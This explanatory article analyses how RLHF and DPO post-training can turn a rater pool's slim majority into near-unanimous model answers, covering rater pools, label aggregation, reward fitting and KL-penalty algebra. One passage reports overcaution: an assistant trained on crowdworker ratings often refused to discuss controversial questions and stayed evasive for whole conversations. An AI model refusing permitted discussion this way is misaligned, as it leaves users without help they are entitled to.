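# Mode collapse as amplification of a small group's feedback in language models

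## What does it mean for training to amplify a small group's view?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. Chat assistants are language models that a developer has trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training uses raters, who are paid contractors or other models used in their place. The raters compare candidate answers, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. A model's pool of raters can be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training steps became standard.

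When an assistant takes the same side of a disputed question nearly every time, its raters may have leaned that way more than the public does. Or the raters may have been divided, and training turned their majority view into a near-unanimous one in the model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate the second possibility with an imagined case in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30 and the model expresses a preference of 90 to 10. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write that standard methods can turn a slight majority in pooled ratings into a strong preference for the majority view. Testing that claim requires care about what the raters do and what one counts.

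### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict text. It continues a passage and has no particular tendency to answer anything. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name and then continues with other politicians, an executive order and calendar entries. A model that has gone through post-training, the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

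Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Contractors wrote the examples for InstructGPT, but according to Lambert, stronger models now write most such examples. Preference optimization follows, in which raters see a prompt and compare two or more replies to it. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine replies, so one ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Other developers show raters two replies and a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the rating to a win for one reply before training.

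In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next fits a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number, the reward *r*, for a prompt and a reply. The fitting assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

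The difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer A. The difference is 0.85 if 70% prefer A and 0.04 if 51% do. An ideal reward model therefore records the size of the majority, so any later exaggeration doesn't come from the reward model losing that information.

The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts probability towards replies that score well. With nothing to hold it back, this process has an extreme end point. Xiao and colleagues take the case of a 51% majority and an accurate reward model, and show that maximizing reward alone leads the model to give only the majority's reply. Developers do hold it back, by means of the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The quantity that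 training maximizes is

average of [ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

over prompts *x* and over replies *y* that the model itself produces. Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. A reply whose probability has risen from 10% to 40% incurs a cost of β times ln 4, or 1.39β. The weight β is the developer's choice, and a small β means strong optimization. (Dierking and colleagues use the letter for the inverse, so their large β is a weak penalty.)

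Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which a model finds text that scores well only because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters. The penalty discourages movement away from the reference model and has no term for how the raters divided. If the reference model gives two replies equal probability, abandoning one of them completely adds a penalty of β ln 2, or about 0.69β, which is small when β is small. The theoretical case for exaggeration starts from an exact formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty.

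Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward is based on correctness rather than preference.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of many possible options. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a topic page on the essayist Gwern's website, describes it as a side effect of RLHF and similar tuning, with examples such as models that steer unrhymed poems towards rhyme or cannot produce random numbers. The page explains that the loss of variety is easy to miss because each reply looks good on its own, often better than before, and the sameness shows only across a large collection of replies.

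A model can give the same answer every time and be working properly, as when it names Paris as the capital of France. Judging whether answers are too alike therefore requires a target to compare them with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines a model as collapsed when its outputs resemble each other more, on average, than the target's do. The paper also reports the opposite error for some combinations of model and dataset, where the model was more varied than the target. For the question of amplification, the target is the pool.

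Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model's replies to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, in which the model can no longer take the other perspective when explicitly instructed to. Neither implies the other. For example, a model may favour one side when the prompt doesn't specify one, yet still argue the opposite case well when a user asks for it. Amplification here refers to the model's default replies.

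### Three shares, two gaps

Suppose 55% of the public and 70% of the pool of people giving feedback think a city should close its centre to private cars. When the question is worded neutrally, 99% of the model's answers are in favour.

The 15-point gap between the public and the pool is skew, which comes from recruitment: who applied, who passed the screening, and where the contractor firm operates. The 29-point gap between the pool and the model is amplification. A perfectly representative pool would remove the skew, but the model might still turn 55% into 95%. A training method that reproduced its pool exactly would leave the model at 70%, still 15 points from the public. Writers often mention both errors together. For example, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that rater demographics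 can cause "implicit biases that models then amplify during training". This combines a claim about recruitment with one about optimization, and each needs its own evidence.

Subtracting percentages is a poor way to compare amplification across questions. Moving from 50% to 60% and moving from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the latter removes ten elevenths of the dissent. A more convenient figure is a ratio of log-odds:

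amplification ratio = ln( m / (1 − m) ) / ln( q / (1 − q) )

where *m* is the model's share and *q* the pool's share for the same answer. The ratio is 1 when the model matches its pool. For 70% turned into 99% it is 4.60 / 0.85, or about 5.4.

| Pool's share | Model's share | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 1 |
| 70% | 90% | 2.6 |
| 70% | 99% | 5.4 |
| 70% | 30% | −1 |
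| 51% | 55% | 5.0 |

Log-odds suit the purpose because reward differences are on the same scale, but the ratio is only a convenience and is unreliable in some cases. The worst is near an even split, where, as the last row of the table shows, a shift of four percentage points gives almost the same ratio as a shift from 70% to 99%. At exactly 50%, the ratio is undefined. A negative ratio means that the model has taken the minority's side, which is a different error from amplification. If a model gives the same answer in all 100 trials, the ratio is infinite, although a true share of 97% could plausibly produce that result. With three or more options, the leading answer may hold only 40% of the pool, in which case its log-odds against all the others are negative and the ratio is no longer straightforward to interpret. The raw percentages should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

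### Repetition, probability and tone

People call a model "one-sided" or "sure of itself" when it gives the same answer whenever anyone asks, assigns a high probability to one answer, or words its answer firmly. These three behaviors don't always occur together.

How often a model repeats an answer depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how the user samples answers. For a choice between two one-word answers, sampling divides the log-odds by the temperature. A model with 70% on "yes" at a temperature of 1 will therefore output "yes" about 85% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it will do so every time, because the software always takes the most likely word. Halving the temperature thus produces an apparent amplification ratio of 2 even in a model that matches its pool exactly. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect, but it makes little difference when the model already strongly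 favors one answer. Doubling the temperature to 2 lowers a 99% probability only to 91%. This is one possible explanation for the complaint in *Generative AI mode collapse* that raising the temperature of tuned models no longer restores variety.

Researchers can read a model's probabilities directly where the developer exposes them. Dierking and colleagues take the probability of each option's label as the first word of the answer, and average it across both orders of the options because order alone can change the choice. They then count each question for the side with the higher average. This tally can reach 100% when the model gives that side only 60% on every question, so it can't be compared with a pool's 70% without the underlying probabilities. The probability of a label also doesn't show what the model will write at length. In the same experiments, some models that no longer picked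 the option they had been told to pick could still argue for it in their own words.

Firm wording is weak evidence that a model exaggerates a majority. One model might reply "Opinions differ, though on balance I would close the centre" in all of 100 trials, which is hesitant in tone but completely uniform. Another might write "Clearly yes" 70 times and "Clearly no" 30 times, sounding certain each time while matching the split in its pool. Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF-trained models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this may earn them better ratings, but their point is mainly about tone.

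Replies that take no side complicate the count. If 60 of 100 replies lay out both positions, 39 favour the closure and one opposes it, the share in favour is 39% of all replies but 97.5% of those that take a side. Either figure is defensible if undecided members of the pool are counted the same way.

### Preferring a reply and holding its opinion

The 70% in the example is the share of people who hold an opinion, but the reward model is trained only on which replies raters chose, and a rater may choose a reply for its clarity, accuracy or manners. In the evaluation instructions they published, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to look for helpful, truthful and harmless output, and to settle borderline cases by asking which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. For the training comparisons, helpfulness came first. None of this asks contractors to vote on a policy.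 Whether professional raters follow such instructions or their own values is an open question, according to Lambert.

A preference is also relative to what was on offer. As Lambert stresses, the chosen reply is only better than the alternatives shown. Suppose that 70% of a pool favour closing the city centre. Given two equally good essays, perhaps 55% prefer the one in favour, because many raters judge the writing and split evenly. If the essay in favour rambles, the figure might be 40%. And if the guidelines discourage taking sides, 95% might prefer a balanced reply that states nobody's opinion. The corresponding reward differences are 0.20, −0.41 and 2.94, where the opinion split would have implied 0.85. (These figures are invented, but nothing in the procedure rules them out.)

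A divided pool of raters can produce a one-sided model at two stages. Raters with divided opinions may give nearly unanimous ratings, and the optimization may then exaggerate whatever majority the ratings contain. Only the second effect is a property of the algorithm. For InstructGPT, the ratings probably differ greatly from the raters' opinions, since just 7.7% of the prompts used to train its reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. Such a model's answers to contested questions are largely extrapolated from ratings of responses to other kinds of prompts.

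### What would count as evidence

Showing amplification requires the answer distributions of the rater pool, the model, and the reference model on the same questions, with the same wording and options. Without the reference model's distribution, a high ratio shows that the model is more one-sided than its raters, but not whether training made it so.

Suppose the pool favors an answer 70% of the time and the trained model gives it 99% of the time. If the reference model gave it 60% of the time, preference optimization pushed the model past the pool and so amplified the pool's view. If the reference model already gave it 99% of the time, preference optimization added nothing, though the ratio of the trained model's log-odds to the pool's is 5.4 in both cases. If the reference model was at 99% and the trained model at 90%, the ratio would be 2.6, so the model would still be more one-sided than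 its pool even though training had moved it towards the pool. The reference model has usually been through SFT and may have imitated answers written by the same contractors, so a researcher who wants to measure the effect of post-training as a whole must also compare the trained model with the base model.

Ratios near 1 across many questions, or high ratios that are no higher than the reference model's, would be evidence against amplification. A stronger test is to train the same starting model on ratings with different splits. If ratings that favor one side 55% of the time and ratings that favor it 90% of the time both produce a model that favors it 99% of the time, the ratings determine which side the model favors but have little effect on how often it does so.

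For commercial models, the distribution of opinions in the rater pool is nearly always unknown. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT contractors covered their demographics and how they liked the work. Lambert finds that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Casper and colleagues, reviewing reports that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, write that the exact cause remains unclear. It is hard to identify without knowing the raters' opinions. Comparing a released model with a public survey measures only the total gap, here the 44 points between 55% and 99%. To find how much of that gap comes from the pool's skew and how much from amplification in training, researchers must either survey the raters or construct the ratings themselves.

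## How small is the pool, and does its disagreement reach the reward model?

Few developers describe the people whose ratings they train on. In 2022, OpenAI did so for InstructGPT and Anthropic did so for an early assistant, and both pools were small. The two papers also explain how the developers turned people's judgments into training labels, a step that can exaggerate a majority before training begins.

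### Who the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They kept the team small to make close communication easier. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, it instead asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing score of six, so agreement with a few OpenAI employees helped decide who joined the pool.

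Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% (four people each), and Americans 17% (three people). More than half of the team did not reply, so these figures may not be representative.

Anthropic recruited more loosely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the researchers began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers checked how well these top contributors wrote, but not which replies they chose, and kept the ones they liked. Adding freelancers from Upwork brought the regular group to around 30. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mostly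 tried to provoke harmful replies. Of the 28 regulars who answered a survey, 68% were white, 82% were between 25 and 44, and 71% had at least a college degree. Of the 115 respondents in the larger group, 82% were white.

The number of raters can overstate how many people shaped the data. If 20 people supply 80% of the comparisons in equal shares, each provides 4% of the training signal, and everyone else combined provides 20%. One prolific rater's unusual taste then has more influence than the same taste shared by a dozen occasional raters.

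People other than the raters also influence which preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. All of this could skew the preferences the model learns, but whether training exaggerates the pool's majority depends on how the raters divided.

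### How often they agreed

The disagreement rates often cited from these papers, 37% and 23%, describe different pairs of people. The 37% comes from Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a sample of some 320 comparisons, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, but they suspected that the sample was a bad one because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The 23% comes from OpenAI contractors who produced none of the training data and agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The contractors who did produce the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the disagreement rate that matters for InstructGPT is 27%.

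The 77.3% is a little surprising because these outside contractors had not taken the screening test. If the two groups rated similar material, the test did not select an unusually like-minded team.

An average agreement rate is weak evidence of how contested any single comparison was. Raters would agree 72.6% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A model that always picks the same response in a given comparison could match the raters' split on none of the comparisons in the first case and on 45% in the second.

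Ouyang and colleagues used the outside contractors to test whether InstructGPT had learned only its own raters' tastes. The outsiders preferred it to GPT-3, the base model, about as often as the training contractors did. The researchers also divided the training contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose choices the reward model had trained on. So the learned preferences carried over well to other contractors from the same two suppliers. But nearly anyone would prefer a model that follows instructions to one that doesn't, and accuracy measures only whether the reward model scored the chosen reply higher, so a reward model that treated every majority as overwhelming would be just as accurate.

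A developer can see where raters disagree only if it collects several judgments of the same comparison and keeps them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets previously public only in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies in each of about 12,000 comparisons. The researchers counted a comparison as diverging if raters favored opposite replies and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that measure, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

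They then read samples of the disputed comparisons to find out why raters disagreed. Length was the most common reason, a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Many other disagreements came from formatting or from a request that could be read in two ways. Errors in a reply, which one rater may notice and another miss, were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. So most of these disagreements were real differences in what people wanted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, also reported significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

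These findings also narrow the claim about amplification, because the minority that loses out in ordinary preference data may only have wanted a reply of a different length or format. None of the ten causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues list is a difference of political or moral opinion, although disputes over when a model should refuse come close.

### When a model or a document does the judging

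The pools of 2022 are a poor guide to who judges now. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides, lists language models as labelers of training data alongside crowdworkers, domain experts and academic researchers. The list is general and doesn't give each group's share of the labeling.

*Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper, reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Partly for this reason, Anthropic replaced the crowdworkers with a model that used written principles to judge which of two replies was less harmful. Training seems to have turned a leaning among the raters into a habit, but without a record of how often they chose evasion, nobody can tell whether the model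 was more evasive than the raters' choices would suggest.

Written principles have since grown into long public documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Company staff write these documents and may argue at length over a clause, but a judge model that applies the clause is given only the final wording. Disagreement among the staff is therefore lost during drafting, before there are any comparisons to label.

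Using a judge model doesn't restore the disagreement lost among human raters. If one model supplies all the comparisons, the pool has one member, and asking it the same question 100 times measures its consistency, not how 100 people would divide. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges in evaluations consistently picked a winner where human raters disagreed. This penalized models that refused a request or asked for clarification, even when some raters preferred that response. The study tested evaluation rather than training, but a judge that behaved the same way in training would produce equally decisive labels.

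Laboratories generally do not disclose how many people rated replies for their current commercial models, who those people were, or what share of the comparisons came from a model. Outsiders can learn from a specification what behavior the company wanted, but not how its raters disagreed.

### What becomes of a 6-to-4 split

Suppose a large pool of raters splits 60 to 40 between two kinds of reply, A and B, and the same choice comes up in many comparisons. The developer draws raters at random and uses some rule to turn their votes into labels. The table shows the labels each rule produces and the difference in reward that best fits them. The last column is the amplification ratio from the previous section, applied to the labels instead of the model.

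| What the developer keeps | Labels for A | Best-fitting reward gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater's vote | 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| One rater's vote per comparison | 60% | 0.41 | 1 |
| The majority of three raters | 65% | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| The majority of five raters | 68% | 0.77 | 1.9 |
| Three raters, unanimous comparisons only | 77% | 1.22 | 3 |
| The majority of the whole pool | 100% | no upper limit | infinite |

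A majority vote among three random raters raises A's share of wins only from 60% to 65%, because a panel of three often contains two people from the minority. Discarding comparisons on which the three disagree distorts the labels more. All three choose A with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three choose B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so A wins 77% of the remaining comparisons and its log-odds triple. If the majority of the whole pool decides each label, B never wins, and every increase in the reward gap improves the fit. Only a short training run or an explicit penalty on large rewards then keeps the gap finite.

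Developers have used most of these rules or something close to them. For InstructGPT, usually only one contractor labeled each comparison because of cost, according to Ouyang and colleagues. They add that more labels would help show where contractors disagree and where one model is therefore unlikely to suit them all. Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as standard when several people rate the same comparison. They also note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out comparisons with high disagreement, which reduced it from about 12,000 comparisons to 10,000. This filter is less strict than requiring unanimity, but it also removes disagreement from the data.

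Collecting one label per comparison needs the fewest labels of any rule in the table, and on average it preserves the split in opinion. But each comparison on its own looks unanimous. The reward model can recover the 60% only by treating many comparisons as instances of the same choice. If it memorizes them one by one, it learns each label as if everyone agreed. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for a single pass over the data because repeated passes led it to overfit quickly. In addition, one contractor normally ranked all the replies to a prompt, so the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine replies all reflect the same person's view.

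Discarding weak preferences can also remove disagreement from the data. Anthropic's crowdworkers indicated how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest setting and gave the rest equal weight, and OpenAI dropped ties. Suppose 60 of 100 people strongly prefer reply A and the other 40 barely prefer reply B. Discarding the weakest preferences leaves 60 labels for A and none for B. If the 60 barely preferred A and the 40 strongly preferred B, only the 40 labels for B would remain. The procedure doesn't inherently favor the larger group, but the remaining labels don't show how many people were nearly indifferent.

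Screening the raters is different because it changes the pool itself. Suppose half of the people who prefer B fail an entry test because they disagree with the researchers. The pool then divides 60 to 20, so A has 75% of it. Under the definitions used here, this is skew, although the effect on the finished model may look the same. Anthropic considered scoring its workers by how well their choices matched a reviewer's and found the measure unreliable. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores because the choice between replies was harder, so selecting for agreement would have removed some of them.

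### Which reply comes out on top

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is absent from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine an assistant for college applicants that has mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers find information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, unhelpful, so the assistant learns to leave it out for everyone.

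Standard reward-model fitting, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, provably ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Reply B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so B receives the highest reward even though a majority puts A first. B's fitted reward is about 0.31 higher than A's, which corresponds to 58% of raters preferring B to A, when only 40% do.

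In this example the reward model gets the split wrong despite having every vote. The error favors B, a compromise that no one ranks last, over A, the majority's first choice. The six could put A on top by pretending to rank B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the method generally creates such incentives to misreport, though a paid contractor with no stake in the answer has little reason to act on them.

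Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend majority labels in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* because these labels avoid the problem. If the developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, A beats B and C, B beats C, and the fitted rewards rank replies by the number of pairs each wins, which is the Copeland rule. They prove that, with complete rankings from every rater, this rule always puts first a reply that most raters rank first, and any reply that wins every head-to-head vote (a Condorcet winner). They also prove that ordinary fitting finds the Condorcet winner when each comparison has exactly one label. Common practice resembles this setup, so they offer the result as an explanation of why RLHF works better than voting theory would predict.

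The proofs are about the order in which replies are ranked. In the example, majority labels record all three pairwise wins as unanimous, just as they would if the whole pool had ranked the replies A, B, C. A developer who wants one best reply loses nothing, but anyone who wants the assistant's answers to reflect the 40% needs that figure, which the majority vote has removed.

The result for single labels guarantees only the winner among the labels collected, which may differ from the pool's winner. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, in which each reply beats one of the others and loses to the other. For a single prompt, one label per comparison therefore picks B more often than A. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge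 that rules for choosing a winner are not enough for a system that produces a distribution of replies. They propose further criteria, and find that RLHF can preserve the ratios between preferences where a single reward scale can represent them, but fails a criterion of fairness across subgroups.

### Do reward models register a split vote?

The best evidence that they do comes from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who checked whether the difference in reward between two replies predicted how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the predictions matched the formula from the previous section very closely. When the training data also included judgments of harmfulness, the reward model was slightly underconfident. On this evidence, the reward models did not exaggerate majorities, at least for replies like those they had trained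 on. The researchers did find serious failures once optimization pushed replies towards much higher scores.

But this kind of calibration cannot distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty in the reward model. If the reward gap implies a 60% preference in each of 1,000 comparisons, people may split 60 to 40 on every one, or they may all agree on every one while the reward model identifies their favorite in only 600. Both cases produce the same calibration plot. Anthropic's test set also excluded the weakest preferences, where disagreement was probably most common.

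Zhang and colleagues could test this directly because they knew how the raters had split on each comparison. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, some on aggregated labels and others on every individual vote, and tested them on 500 unseen comparisons from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref. For each comparison, they measured how strongly a model's scores favored the higher-scoring reply.

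The reward model trained on majority labels implied an average preference of 79% on MultiPref comparisons where nobody opposed the majority, while the one trained on all votes implied 67%. Where most raters called the comparison a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Skywork-Reward, a public model, implied 84% when raters agreed and 76% when most saw a tie. The researchers report that reward gaps on disputed comparisons resembled those on agreed ones, even after training on every vote.

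One of the reward models was trained on aggregated labels to predict helpfulness scores. On HelpSteer2, its scores for the two replies in a comparison differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.22 when they diverged. The average gap was 1.34 when each reply had raters who strongly preferred it. Disagreement therefore reduced the gap by only about a fifth, and by less where opinions were most sharply opposed.

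How bad this is depends on what a perfect reward model would have done. Disputed comparisons in MultiPref include those in which three raters opposed one, for which an implied preference near 75% would be about right. The measure also can't fall below 50%, because it is always calculated for the higher-scoring reply. And 79% is low for comparisons with no dissenters. The reward models seem to have moderate confidence across the board, which understates near-unanimous preferences and overstates narrow majorities. The narrow majorities matter more for amplification, because a reward model that turns a slim majority into a moderate one has already enlarged it before optimization starts.

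Both groups suggest replacing the single reward with a distribution, so that a reply can have a middling average and a wide spread. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved the detection of disputed comparisons by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried their version on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had looked for helpful replies and others for harmless ones. It detected where the two aims conflicted without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Pooled labels can therefore retain traces of a hidden division. This division came from two sets of instructions, however, and divisions between people with opposed views may be harder to detect.

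In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with public opinion by having them score every possible answer to survey questions. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 Pew Research Center questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle converted the scores into shares that add up to 100% and measured how closely these matched the shares of people who gave each answer, with 1 as a perfect match. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from people with recorded demographics, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the reward models. Although the reward models differed in how closely they matched respondents, they largely agreed on which income groups and parties they matched best. The closest match overall was with people from the American South with less formal education.

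This is informative about skew, but much less so about split votes. Nobody surveyed the raters behind these seven reward models, so a mismatch with the public could have come from the pool, the labels or the fitting. A reward model can also do well on the measure used for PRISM by having no preference. If the public divides 60 to 40, a reward model that scored both answers equally would get about 0.91, while one that implied 95 to 5 would get about 0.63, despite having the correct majority.

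With a KL penalty, the trained language model depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Elle treats the level as less important than the order, reasoning that reward models with the same rankings would train the same language model. That would be true if training maximized reward without the penalty.

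## Why can training turn a slim majority into near-unanimity?

The combined effect of the reward gap and the KL penalty can be worked out with simple algebra when there are only two possible answers. In the earlier example of a proposal to close a city centre to private cars, suppose the model can reply only "close it" (A) or "keep it open" (B). A share *p* of the ratings favors A. The reference model gives A with probability *s*, and the trained model gives it with probability *m*. The best *m* maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty.

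### The two-answer case

The formula for fitting the reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, makes the reward gap equal to the log-odds of the preference:

r_A − r_B = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The gap is 0.20 for a 55% majority and 1.39 for an 80% majority. The quantity to maximize is

m · r_A + (1 − m) · r_B − β · [ m · ln(m / s) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m) / (1 − s)) ]

Moving a little probability from B to A earns the reward gap on the replies that change. It also raises the penalty, by β times the distance in log-odds between the model and the reference model. The first steps away from the reference model therefore cost almost nothing, and later steps cost more. The best *m* lies where the gain and the cost of a further step are equal:

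ln( m / (1 − m) ) = ln( s / (1 − s) ) + (1/β) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

The same result in terms of odds is

m / (1 − m) = s / (1 − s) × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

So the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the pool's odds raised to the power 1/β. DPO has the same optimum, because it fits β times the model's change in log-odds directly to the log-odds of the ratings. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent result for both methods in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so 1/β is between 10 and 100.

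The table shows the trained model's share for A when the reference model is even (*s* = 50%).

| Ratings favoring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When the reference model favors neither answer, training multiplies the pool's log-odds by exactly 1/β in every row. The trained model therefore reproduces the pool's split at β = 1, while at β = 0.1 its log-odds are ten times the pool's.

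Training exaggerates the majority because the objective doesn't reward the model for matching B's share of replies to its share of supporters. Suppose the pool favors A by 55 to 45 and the model starts by choosing A and B equally often. Abandoning B would change half the replies, each for a gain of 0.20, so the average reward would rise by 0.10. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.07. The optimum keeps some B replies because changing the last few would add the most to the penalty, but it still chooses A 88% of the time.

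The effect does not require a majority. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to any number of answers, provided that a single reward scale fits all the comparisons. The share of raters who like each answer best then replaces *p*. If 40% of raters like one answer best and 30% like each of two others best, the trained model gives the leading answer 90% of the time, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equally often.

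The same power also amplifies any exaggeration in the labels. If raters prefer one response 60% of the time, a majority vote of three raters picks it 65% of the time. At β = 0.1, training turns that 65% into 99.8%, compared with 98% if it had used individual votes.

### When the reference model leans the other way

Reference models are rarely evenly split. With the pool still at 55% for closing the centre and β at 0.1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of supporting closure by about 7.4. If the reference model supports closure in 80% of its answers, the trained model does so in 97%. If it starts at 20%, it ends at 65%, which is still more one-sided than the pool. But if it starts at 5%, it ends at only 28%, so nearly three in four of its answers still take the pool's minority position.

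Even a small β therefore doesn't guarantee amplification beyond the pool. With a 55% majority, the trained model favors the majority's answer more strongly than the pool does only if the reference model gives that answer more than about 14% of the time. This threshold falls quickly as the majority grows, to about 2.5% for a 60% majority and about four in a million for an 80% majority, so the reference model's leaning can easily outweigh a slim majority but hardly ever a large one.

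This complicates the idea that training exaggerates slim majorities in particular. Slim majorities have the most room to grow, but they are also where the raters' opinions influence the outcome least. On a question that divides the raters 51 to 49, the ratings multiply the odds by only 1.5 at β = 0.1, so the trained model mostly keeps the leaning it had after supervised fine-tuning.

### Is the KL penalty the cause or the brake?

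Three research groups start from the same formula and emphasize different parts of it. In their 2024 paper on algorithmic bias, Xiao and colleagues focus on the reference model. They show that, with a perfect reward model and β = 1, the trained model matches the pool only if the reference model is evenly split. If 55% of the pool prefers an answer and the reference model gives it 90% of the time, the trained model gives it 92% of the time. The trained model can also keep favoring an answer that most of the pool rejects. If only 30% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives it 99% of the time, training at β = 1 only lowers that to 98%.

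The theorem about preference collapse covers the limiting case. If the reference model gives a reply with probability 0 or 1, the trained model must do the same, even if most raters preferred otherwise. Language models generally give every possible reply at least a little probability, so the theorem describes a limit that real models may approach. Close to that limit, a large enough reward gap or a small enough β can still make the reference model's less likely reply the more likely one after training.

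Slocum and colleagues emphasize the size of β. Their diagnosis is in tension with the first one, because lowering β reduces the reference model's influence but strengthens the pool's preference. In the example with a 30% minority and a 99% reference model, β = 0.1 would lower the share for A from 98% to 2%. A value near 0.16 would happen to give 30%, but it would give the wrong share on most other questions.

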